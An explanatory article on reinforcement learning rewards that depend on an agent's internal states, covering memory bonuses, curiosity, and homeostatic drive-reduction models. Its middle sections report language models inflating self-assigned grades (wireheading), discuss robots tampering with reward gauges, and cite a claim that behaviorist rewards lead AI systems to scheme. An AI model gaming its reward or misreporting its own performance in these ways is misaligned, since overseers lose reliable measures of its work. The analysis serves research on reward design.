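# Reward signals that depend on an agent's internal states

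## Reward, agent and environment in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In most applications, this number depends on events in the world, such as winning a game, picking up a can or giving an answer that a human reader liked. The mathematics doesn't require this, and a designer can also make the reward depend on what goes on inside the machine that contains the agent, such as how full its battery is, what it has in memory, how confident it is or how fast its errors are falling. Similarly, food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one.

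Sutton and Barto (2018) write in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that rewards based on an agent's internal states let the agent learn to control the "cognitive architecture" of which it is a part. How far this holds depends on which internal state sets the reward and what the agent can do to that state. It also depends on an unusual idea of what an agent is, which is easier to explain once the basic terms are defined.

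### The basic terms

At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The reward signal is the number that comes back. The agent tries to maximize reward over the long run, so it needs some way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted return,

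G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 when it comes at the next step, as 0.9 a step later and as 0.81 the step after that. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a certain policy. A learning agent has to estimate this from experience.

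The textbook illustrates these terms with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its battery has two levels, high and low. At either level the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and at the low level it can also drive home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as letters, so this example uses numbers chosen for convenience. Searching brings in 2 cans a step on average, and waiting brings in 1. A search drains a high battery to low half the time and runs a low battery flat half the time, and γ is 0.9.

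A robot that always waits has a value of 10 in both states. A robot that always searches does worse, with a value of 8.75 on a high battery and 6.25 on a low one, because the rescues cost more than the extra cans bring in. Now let the robot search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Its values satisfy two equations:

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

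The solution gives values of about 13.8 with a high battery and 12.4 with a low one, the highest of the three policies. Recharging earns no reward itself, but it leads to a state from which the agent can expect more reward. The value function lets the agent take this into account.

The same terms apply to language models, the networks behind chatbots. The model is the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it produces a response through a long run of such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second network, the reward model, on many examples of good and bad behavior. The language model then writes a response, the reward model gives it a single number as a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Where a program can check the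 answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the check can supply the score instead. Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that the reward model's input is the finished text. The language model's activations, the numerical states inside the network that produced the text, are not used to compute the score.

### Where the agent ends

The can-collecting robot carries its battery inside its casing, but the battery level is part of the environment because Sutton and Barto place outside the agent "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent". The robot can drain the battery by searching or recharge it by driving home, but it cannot set the level to high at will. By the same rule, a robot's motors, linkages and sensors usually belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The agent is roughly the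 part that makes choices and learns to make better ones.

Sutton and Barto also place reward outside the agent, although they accept that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. They have a further reason for doing so, which is that the reward computation defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". An agent that could set its own reward would have no task left, since it could pick the highest number. The boundary between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may therefore know exactly how its reward is computed and still find it hard to earn, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it.

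States and actions can both be mental. For example, a state can be that the agent is unsure where an object is or has just been surprised, and an action can be choosing what to think about or where to direct attention. One robot can also contain several agents, and the decisions of a high-level agent then form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. The boundary between agent and environment depends on which states, actions and rewards the designer has chosen for the problem.

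All of this is a convention for describing problems and guarantees nothing about any actual machine. The "must" in the sentence about reward is a requirement for the designer, and a computer that runs both the agent and the reward computation could fail to meet it. The word "arbitrarily" also covers a wide range of cases. The robot cannot set its battery level at will, but it can strongly influence it, and the −3 for a flat battery is meant to make it use that influence.

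### The internal environment

The textbook's first edition had already warned against equating the agent with a whole animal or robot. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) illustrated the point with a diagram. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for the environment, which contains a "critic" that computes the reward. The 2004 diagram divides the environment into two parts. The external environment is the world outside the animal or robot. The internal environment is everything inside the animal or robot except the learner, and it includes the critic, which the paper describes as being "in an animal's head".

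When the environment is split into internal and external parts, the agent no longer deals with the outside world directly. It sends decisions to the internal environment, which acts on the world, takes in sensations, and passes states and rewards back to the agent. The agent and the internal environment together make up what people ordinarily call the organism. A pat on the head can still serve as a reward, but the agent learns from the number that the internal environment produces in response.

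Designers normally write a new reward function for every problem, for instance 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss. An animal uses one motivational system for many problems, and Chentanez and colleagues wanted, partly for practical reasons, a critic that was equally general. In their test in a simulated playroom, the critic added reward for changes in light and sound that the agent's learned models had failed to predict, which is a simple form of curiosity.

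In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) writes the state as a pair of internal and external components, s = (sⁱ, sᵉ), and reward can depend on either or both. Praise is an external trigger for reward, while drinking water when thirsty combines an external event with an internal condition. Recalling a memory or having a thought could trigger reward without any external event. The agent's actions can also be internal, and Barto gives the examples of releasing a hormone and adjusting a processing parameter.

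Barto distinguishes the "vegetative" side of the internal environment, such as blood sugar, from an "informational" side made up of memories, beliefs and knowledge. He includes the agent's current policy, value function and model of the world among the things that could influence reward. It seems odd to count the value function as something the agent cannot change at will, since it changes every time the agent learns. But this makes sense if "agent" means only the process that selects actions, because that process cannot choose its value function. It only acts, and the learning rule then updates the value function from the results. Barto himself keeps the sources of reward outside the agent for the modest reason that the agent "cannot exert complete control over them".

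### The claim of 2018

Sutton and Barto end their textbook's section on designing reward signals by noting that the agent may be one component of a larger behaving system. Reward can then be influenced by things inside that system, such as motivational states, memories, ideas and "even hallucinations". It can also depend on properties of the learning process, such as how much progress learning is making. They expect this to let the agent learn to control the cognitive architecture around it, and to pick up knowledge and skills that would be difficult to learn from a reward signal tied only to external events.

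The passage is a single paragraph and reports no experiment, but the pages just before it give some support to the point about knowledge and skills. Sutton and Barto argue there that an agent with limited senses, computing power or time to learn can sometimes get closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different goal. In their example from evolution, animals cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so they could not learn a good diet from a reward based on nutrition. A built-in liking for certain tastes mostly works as a substitute. Sutton and Barto also cite computational experiments in which an outer search, in the role of evolution, tested reward signals on learning agents. The agents' performance depended heavily on details of the reward signal, and intuition alone was not always enough to find a good one.

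This is a good argument for substitute rewards but a weaker one for internal rewards. Taste is at least partly a response to something outside the body, and a designer could often find a useful substitute without looking inside the agent. Learning progress is a better candidate for an internal reward, because measuring the outside world alone would not reveal how much the agent is learning from it.

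To control part of its architecture, an agent must have internal actions, which are choices that change an internal state directly, such as storing an item in memory or thinking for longer. Making reward depend on the memory does not provide those actions. An agent that already has them might learn to use them well from external reward alone, if a well-kept memory helps it win more games. Sutton and Barto write that internally sensitive rewards make such control possible, but they do not claim that nothing else could. A useful test would compare agents that have the same internal actions but different rewards. If the agent with purely external reward learns to manage its memory just as well, the internal reward was not needed for that control.

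The same section of the textbook warns that agents can discover unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways to make their environments deliver reward. When the environment includes the agent's own memories and beliefs, these can include ways of manipulating those memories and beliefs.

### Internal, intrinsic and non-behaviorist rewards

Sutton and Barto connect these ideas to "intrinsically-motivated reinforcement learning". The two are related, but "intrinsic" and "internal" mean different things, and a more recent term, "behaviorist", marks a distinction that matches neither.

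Rewards are classed as internal or external by the source of the information they depend on. An internal-state reward depends at least partly on variables inside the larger system that contains the learner, while an external reward depends only on the world and the agent's outward behavior. Where the reward is computed doesn't distinguish the two, since, as Barto and Şimşek observe in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, "all reward is intrinsic" once the critic sits inside the organism. Many rewards draw on both sources. Barto, Singh and Lewis give two examples in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The reward from food depends on the food and on how sated the animal is, and the reward from curiosity depends on an event and on how well the learner could predict it. Both count as internal-state rewards under this definition.

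In psychology, intrinsic motivation means motivation to do something for its own sake. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan object that researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning sometimes use "intrinsic" to mean "internal". They distinguish the two with the example of a child doing homework. If he does it to avoid punishment by his parents, his motive is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he hopes to get a certain job one day, his motive is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. If he does it because he enjoys the problems, his motive is internal and intrinsic.

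Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a more exact test for intrinsic motivation in machines, which they take from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. By this test, a drive to seek out surprising situations of any kind is intrinsic, but a drive to find food or water to keep the body in balance is not, even though it is internal.

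Barto and Şimşek instead tie extrinsic reward to one particular problem and define intrinsic reward as reward that helps an agent learn to solve a wide class of problems. Barto later replaced this sharp distinction with a continuum, from behavior with a direct link to evolutionary success, such as eating, to behavior with a long and uncertain link, such as play. All these definitions agree about curiosity, but they can disagree about other cases. A reward for staying charged would help a robot in almost any task, so it might be intrinsic by Barto and Şimşek's definition, but it plainly is not by Oudeyer and Kaplan's.

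Byrnes introduced the term "behaviorist" for a reward function that depends only on externally visible actions, behaviors or the state of the world. He considers almost every reward function in the literature behaviorist, including the reward models that score chatbots, and gives curiosity as an exception. He argues that behaviorist rewards eventually lead to AI systems that scheme against their developers. In *Reward function design*, he describes non-behaviorist rewards as "interpretability-based", where interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

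Byrnes's distinction is close to the one between external and internal-state rewards, but the two differ on rewards that depend on the agent's body. A robot's battery is inside the robot, so a reward for a full battery is an internal-state reward. But anyone with a voltmeter could check the battery without examining the network that makes the decisions, so the reward is behaviorist on a natural reading of Byrnes's definition. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property, such as honesty, from a network's activations. A reward based on a probe is not behaviorist. It is also not intrinsic by Berlyne's test, because it depends on what the activations mean.

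| Reward for | Depends on internal states? | Intrinsic, by the test of Oudeyer and Kaplan? | Behaviorist, in the sense of Byrnes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a board game | No | No | Yes |
| Text that a reward model scores highly | No | No | Yes |
| A full battery | Yes | No | Probably |
| Events the agent failed to predict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activations that a probe classifies as honest | Yes | No | No |

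## How much control the agent has over the states that set its reward

An internal-state reward is a function R(s, m, a, u), where s is the state of the world and m is an internal state of the agent, such as a need, a memory or a level of confidence. The variable a is the agent's outward action, such as moving or giving an answer, and u is its internal action, such as storing an item in memory. An external reward is a function R(s, a), which does not depend on m or u.

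If reward depends on m, the state in the decision problem has to include m. Sutton and Barto require a state to include everything about the past that affects the future, which they call the Markov property. Suppose a drink of water earns 1 when the agent is thirsty and 0 when it isn't, and the agent is thirsty half the time. If the state covers only the agent's location and the water in front of it, the same action in the same state sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. The agent learns the average, 0.5, and is as likely to drink when it has just drunk as when it is thirsty. If the state includes thirst, the agent can learn a separate value for each condition, and also that a drink now makes the next one worth less.

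The agent's power over m depends on the rule that updates m at each step, and above all on whether u appears in that rule. Including m in the state doesn't give the agent any power over it.

### Indirect, constrained and free control

Blood sugar rises when an animal eats and falls as it moves about. If the animal has only outward actions, it has indirect control over its blood sugar, m, whose next value depends on its present value, the state of the world, s, and the animal's action, a: m′ = f(m, s, a). A reward for keeping blood sugar near its target then teaches the animal about the world, such as where to find food, because it can earn that reward only by acting in the world.

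A memory can give the agent more control. *Learning What to Memorize* (Demir, 2021) gives an agent two memory actions alongside its movements. "Push" adds the current observation to memory, dropping the oldest one if the memory is full, and "skip" leaves the memory unchanged. The next memory is m′ = f(m, o, u), where m is the current memory, o is the current observation and u is the memory action. The agent's control is constrained because it can choose whether to remember something, but can only remember what it has observed.

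Under free control, the rule is m′ = u. For example, if a language model reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and nobody checks the report, it can give any number, however good or bad its answer is.

*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) compares constrained and free memories. The paper calls the memory "external" because it lies outside the learner, but it is part of the larger system and so counts as an internal state here. In one problem, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down. A button switches the force off, and one bit of memory can record whether the agent has pressed it. An agent with free control of the bit can record that the force is off before it has pressed the button. Its estimate of future reward then goes up, because "force off" normally means that the cookie is within easy reach, but nothing in the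 world has changed. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that this can make learning unstable, and a memory that could hold only real observations worked better in their tests. The reward in this problem comes only from the cookie, so free control over an internal state can mislead an agent even when the reward doesn't depend on that state.

### A language model that grades itself

The risk is greater when the agent has free control over the reward itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies this extreme case, in which a language model writes an answer, then grades it between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. The paper uses "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

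Suppose an agent can always take an action that earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. The agent then does better by always taking that action than by ever working honestly. If the discount rate is γ, always taking the action earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. Working honestly for one step and then behaving as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive for every discount rate. For example, if r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the first total is 10 and the second is at most 9.8.

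The proof describes the best policy but doesn't show that a real model will learn it. Africa and Ting therefore trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news stories in one sentence. In one version of the training, the reward was the model's own grade. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score.

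The clearest result came from Llama on the summaries. When its own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. (These accuracy scores measure overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 is less bad than it sounds.)

Only part of the inflation came from the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not. The models were already overconfident, and the link to reward seems to account for only about 0.37 of the gap. On sentiment, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade set the reward. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. Unrestricted control over the grade removes the incentive to do the task well, but a model that can already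 do the task may keep doing it.

### A bonus for a full memory

Constrained control is harder to judge. In an invented example, an agent sees a cue, either "left" or "right", and after a delay has to report which one it saw. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a guess is right half the time. The agent's memory holds one item. Storing the cue lowers the agent's total reward by 0.2, perhaps because it takes time in which the agent could have earned something else. (*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes one design in which changing the memory uses up a time step.) Storing junk, meaning some irrelevant observation, doesn't lower the reward. The designer wants the agent to use its memory and adds a bonus b for a full one.

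The table shows the value of each choice, ignoring discounting for now. The values in the middle column leave out the reward for right answers but include the penalty for storing the cue.

| What the agent stores | No bonus | Bonus, but no payment for answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | 0.8 | b − 0.2 | 0.8 + b |
| Junk | 0.5 | b | 0.5 + b |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent learns to store the cue when there is no bonus, but it learns to store junk when the bonus is its only reward. Under the bonus alone, the cue would only tie with junk even if storing the cue carried no penalty either. When the agent receives both rewards, storing the cue earns 0.3 more than storing junk, whatever the size of b. The bonus makes a full memory more attractive than an empty one regardless of what it holds, so only the reward for right answers favors the cue.

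The agent has limited control over what its memory contains, since it cannot store a cue it never saw. But the bonus depends only on whether the memory is full, and the agent controls that freely because it can always fill the memory with something. The control that matters is over the particular property that sets the reward. A bonus for holding the cue would avoid the problem, but the designer would have to know in advance which item would be useful.

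The bonus can do more harm if the agent receives it repeatedly. Suppose a full memory earns b at every step, including the step on which the agent answers, and that answering ends the episode. The discount rate is 0.9. An agent that has stored the cue gets 1 + b if it answers now. If it never answers, it gets

b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b

The agent does better by never answering when 10b is greater than 1 + b, that is, when b is above 1/9, or about 0.11. If b is 0.12, for instance, the agent gets 1.12 by answering and 1.2 by holding the cue and never answering. An agent that could plan from the start would not store the cue at all, because holding junk earns the same 10b without the penalty for storing the cue.

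Sutton and Barto warn that well-meant supplementary rewards can keep an agent from ever reaching the overall goal. They suggest leaving the reward unchanged and giving the value function a better initial guess, which experience can then correct. In the example, the agent could start by guessing that a full memory is valuable.

A "shaping" reward has a similar effect. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes shaping rewards as additions that leave the best policy unchanged, and cites a proof that adding one is equivalent to changing the initial guess. In the usual version, the agent would receive 0.9b when it fills its memory, lose 0.1b on each step that the memory stays full, and lose b when it answers. The discounted total is zero whether the agent answers early, late or never, so it gains nothing by waiting.

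Demir avoids the problem in another way, by making sure that the bonus is never positive. At each step it equals

β × [Σ(1 − P(o)) − c]

where the sum runs over the observations in memory, P(o) is how often each one occurs, c is the number of items the memory can hold, and β sets the strength of the bonus. With room for one item and β at 1, an empty memory costs the agent 1 a step, and a memory of something that occurs 10% of the time costs 0.1. Because every memory costs something, the agent has no reason to put off finishing the task.

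This bonus can still favor the wrong item. Suppose that in the cue example, the cue makes up 25% of what the agent observes and junk makes up 5%. Storing the junk then saves 0.2 a step, which outweighs the cue's advantage of 0.3 after a delay of only two steps. Demir's method assumes that rare observations are the useful ones. This was reasonable in his mazes, where corners and junctions were rare and identified the agent's location, but he accepts that other problems may need other rules.

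### Internal actions and credit for them

The cue example is relevant to Sutton and Barto's claim about learning to control a cognitive architecture. The agent needs an internal action, storing the cue, and a way to assign credit to that action. The reward for a right answer arrives only after the delay, so the learning algorithm has to trace it back to the earlier decision to store the cue. The value function can do this by assigning a high value to holding the cue, just as it led the can-collecting robot to recharge.

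Neither the action nor the credit requires an internal-state reward. An agent with no bonus learns to store the cue because storing it is worth 0.8 and the alternatives are worth 0.5. Peshkin and colleagues rewarded agents only for the task, and the agents learned to set and clear a memory bit that recorded whether a cart was loaded. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue more generally that if the reward stays external, giving an agent a memory cannot make its best possible policy worse, because the agent can always ignore the memory. This guarantee does not hold with a bonus for using the memory, because a large enough bonus stops the agent from answering at all.

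An agent whose reward depends on its internal states may learn the wrong kind of control over them, even if it has the right internal actions. For example, it may fill its memory with useless information or give itself the highest score.

The argument that internal-state rewards are unnecessary assumes that the internal state affects the external reward. Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep people's names out of its memory, but the names make no difference to its answers. An external reward would then be the same with or without the names, so the agent could learn to leave them out only from a reward that depended on its memory.

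Delay is another limit. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a delay of nine steps, the advantage of knowing the cue over guessing shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.19, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for storing it. Even when storing an item is worthwhile, an agent can take a long time to learn this from a distant reward. Demir's agent learned slowly without a bonus and faster with a small one.

Singh and colleagues give a more dramatic example of an internal-state reward that helped. A simulated bird lives on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one of them, and whenever the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches it. It also plans as if its current observation were the full state of the world, so it does not use the fact that it has just found a corridor empty.

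Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function that led the bird to eat the most worms in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The best function gave a small weight to eating and a much larger weight to taking an action the bird had not recently taken in the same place. This second part depends on the bird's record of its past actions, which is an internal state.

With that reward, the bird ate about 409 worms on average. With a reward for eating alone, it ate about one, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. When it moved at random, it ate about 61.

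This is strong evidence that an internal-state reward can help an agent with limited abilities. But the bird has no internal actions, so it can change its record only indirectly, by moving around the grid, and it learns to search the corridors more thoroughly. The experiment did not include a bird that could choose to remember which corridors it had checked. Such a bird might have learned to search well from a reward for eating alone.

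### Do the three kinds of control differ only in cost?

One objection to distinguishing indirect, constrained and free control is that a sufficiently capable agent can set any variable it likes, so the three differ only in how much effort this takes. A robot with a screwdriver could open its own casing and rewire its battery gauge to show a full charge. Barto counts releasing a hormone as an internal action, and the hormone glucagon raises blood sugar. An agent that could release glucagon could therefore raise its blood sugar without finding food, at least until its body's stores of sugar ran out.

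Africa and Ting's proof can be extended to show how much reward an agent would give up to control the states that set its reward. Suppose it can give up some reward once and then receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, when honest work would earn it 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 0.2 a step adds up to 2, so the agent should give up any amount below 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, it should give up any amount below 20. A fixed loss therefore deters only agents that discount the future heavily enough, so the objection is largely right for an agent that is both capable and patient.

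The effort needed to change the state that sets the reward also affects whether an agent that learns by trial and error is likely to discover how. A model that grades its own answers will sometimes give a high grade by chance, and training immediately makes high grades more likely. A robot that needs a screwdriver to change its reward would have to stumble on a long series of steps, and only the last would be rewarded. This difficulty protects less against reward tampering if the agent can work out how its reward is computed, because it could then start tampering without first succeeding by chance.

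An agent tends to learn the easiest way it can find to reach a rewarded state, so a reward teaches the intended behavior only if that behavior is the easiest way. An animal with ordinary abilities can raise its blood sugar most easily by finding food and eating it, while a model that grades itself can get a high grade most easily by writing down a high number. The same reward for a full battery could teach one robot to recharge and another to rewire its gauge. The kind of control an agent has therefore depends on its abilities as well as on the internal state, and a designer has to reconsider it whenever the agent gains new actions or gets better at using the ones it has.

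## Rewards that depend on needs such as hunger

An animal's body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a shortage of something the body needs creates a drive, such as hunger, and that anything that reduces the drive acts as a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a reward function. The function is useful to study because a few lines of algebra show what an agent that maximizes this reward will do.

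### Reward as a fall in drive

Each need has a current level, h, and a set point, the level at which the body works best. The drive, D, measures how far the levels are from their set points. The reward for any event is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If the drive rises, the reward is negative.

Suppose an agent has one need, energy, with a set point of 10. Its drive is (10 − h)², where h is its current energy level, and a meal adds 3 to h.

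| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The meal is worth three times as much to a very hungry agent as to a slightly hungry one, and an agent that is nearly full gets a negative reward for eating it. The squared drive also makes the agent cautious. At an energy of 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 is worth 27, while a coin flip between a meal of 6 and nothing is worth either 36 or 0, which averages 18.

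For several needs, Keramati and Gutkin use the formula

D = (Σ |set pointᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over the needs and the modeler chooses n and m. With one need, n = 4 and m = 2 give the squared drive above. With two needs, the same values make the needs compete. Suppose the agent with an energy of 4 is also 6 units short of water. Its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, before the meal and √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or about 37.1, after it. The meal is now worth about 13.8 instead of 27, because severe thirst makes food less rewarding.

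An agent rewarded for drive reduction cannot gain by making itself hungry. If its energy falls from 7 to 4, it receives a reward of -27. A meal that restores its energy to 7 one step later gives a reward of 27, but with a discount rate of 0.9 that is worth only 24.3, so the agent has a net loss of 2.7. Under the simpler reward from the previous section, which was 1 for a drink when the agent was thirsty and 0 when it wasn't, an agent could get more reward by becoming thirsty more often.

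### Why maximizing reward keeps the agent near its set points

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted return is then

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, appears as −D₁ in the first reward and as +γD₁ in the second, which makes −(1 − γ)D₁ altogether. Collecting the other terms in the same way gives

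G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives. The policy with the highest return is therefore the one that keeps the agent closest to its set points, as measured by that sum. This holds for any drive function, as long as γ is below 1 and the drive stays bounded.

Suppose the agent starts at an energy of 4, has two meals available and uses no energy between them. If it eats both immediately, one after the other, its return is 27 + 0.9 × 9, or 35.1. The formula gives the same answer, 36 − 0.1 × 9. If the agent waits ten steps before eating, its return is about 12.2.

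Without discounting (γ = 1), the later drives drop out of the formula, and the rewards over any period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Both plans then earn 36, and so does a plan in which the agent nearly starves before eating enough to return to 10. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount.

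That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an agent instead received −D at every step, it would minimize its total deviation over a lifetime even without discounting. The argument therefore explains discounting in animals only if their rewards are falls in drive.

The connection with shaping rewards, which Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) mention in their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, makes the role of discounting clearer. If D′ is the drive after a step, the reward for that step splits into two parts:

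D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first part is a shaping reward, which doesn't change the best policy. The second is a small penalty for whatever drive remains, and only this penalty makes one policy better than another. When γ is 1, there is no penalty.

An agent can leave the set point for a while and still keep the discounted sum low. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, in which the body departs from its normal temperature to fight an infection. Discounting can also produce bad choices. With γ at 0.9, a drive of 1 at the next step lowers the return by 0.1. A drive of 100, which means no energy at all, lowers it by only about 0.06 if it occurs 50 steps from now and lasts one step. The agent would accept future starvation to avoid slight hunger now. A designer who wants the agent to prepare for winter needs a γ much closer to 1.

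### What the theory explains about animals

Under this formula, an agent can also increase its return by acting before a need arises, because the drive it prevents would have lowered that return. Keramati and Gutkin test this prediction against an experiment on ethanol, which cools the body. Animals received an injection every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day their temperature fell clearly below normal, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without an injection, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had apparently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue.

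Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to the cue by warming themselves or doing nothing. The ethanol then lowered their temperature in either case. Doing nothing took them further from their set point and made the reward more negative, so the agents learned to warm themselves. When the injections stopped, the same response raised their temperature above the set point, as it had in the animals.

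Warming the body is an internal action, so this simulation fits Sutton and Barto's claim that rewards that depend on internal states let an agent learn to control the system around it. A reward based only on outside events could fail to teach the response, since a cold animal in a cage may get just as much food as a warm one. But the simulated agents had only two choices, and the modelers had designed one of them to be the right remedy.

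A learned reflex to the cue could also explain the original result. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make a more demanding prediction, that an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals coming cold. A rival theory, predictive homeostasis, treats such preparation as purely reflexive.

The theory also fits the simpler finding that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. It fits results from "progressive ratio" tests too, in which each portion of food requires more effort than the last, and rats give up later when the portions are bigger. The formula produces these effects, as well as the competition between needs, when n is greater than m and both are greater than 1. The modelers chose this range to match known behavior, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

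Some evidence comes from dopamine neurons, which signal rewards and predictions of reward. Yoshida and colleagues cite studies in which these signals changed with an animal's internal state. One study traced a pathway that carries information about the body's fluid balance to dopamine neurons, and found that mice could learn to prefer drinks that rehydrated them better. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to the appetite for salt.

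An animal finds food rewarding at once, but its body takes time to absorb the food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much the food will reduce the drive. They suggest that errors in this estimate can explain why animals overeat very tasty food.

Falls in drive cannot be an animal's only source of reward. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led psychologists to reject Hull's theory as a complete account of motivation. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food, and exploring stays rewarding even when it no longer does. These findings count against a reply Hull could make, that animals learn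 to value exploration because it has led to food. Curiosity therefore needs a different explanation from eating and drinking, which homeostatic rewards seem to explain well.

### Agents that share a partner's needs

The drive can also include the needs of another agent. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based a simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat its food or pass it to a partner, who can only wait. Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

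Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, with 20 training runs of each. One was rewarded only for reducing its own drive and could not observe the partner's energy. Another had the same reward but could observe it. In a third version, the possessor could not observe the partner's energy, but its drive included the partner's drive at half weight:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

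The fourth version combined this coupled drive with the ability to observe the partner.

The possessors with uncoupled drives rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner needed it, and their runs stayed short. The possessors with coupled drives learned to share whether or not they could observe the partner, and their runs lasted much longer. Those that could not observe the partner passed food very often, while those that could passed it mainly when the partner's energy was low.

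The drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and about 0.05 when it is high, a difference of about 2.95. When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing food reduces the coupled drive by half of that difference, about 1.47. It also exposes the possessor to a 10% chance of low energy, an expected loss of about 0.29. Without the coupling, passing food brings the possessor only this expected loss, even if it can see that the partner is hungry.

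In a harder version, the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it along a row of five positions. It also had to infer the partner's energy from an "expression", five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from that energy. The same network produced the possessor's own expressions, so the possessor could learn to interpret those and then read the partner's in the same way.

With an uncoupled drive, the pair survived for about 356 steps on average when the possessor received the partner's expression directly. With a coupled drive alone, they survived for about 2,147. The best version, which had a coupled drive and also used the inferred energy to choose actions, reached about 2,812, but the uncertainty ranges of the last two figures overlap. When the possessor had not learned to read expressions, pairs with a coupled drive survived for only about 1,100 to 1,600 steps.

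The partner's energy is external to the possessor, so a designer could describe the same reward as one for keeping the partner fed, without mentioning empathy. The experiments are good evidence that an agent will help when its reward includes another agent's need and it can detect or guess that need. They don't show that the reward has to depend on the agent's own internal state.

### Rewarding something other than the goal

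In homeostatic learning, the agent's goal is to meet its needs. Designers usually have some other goal, such as collecting cans. A limited agent can sometimes do better at that goal with a substitute reward, similar to an animal's liking for certain tastes, than with the more obvious choice of a reward for the goal itself.

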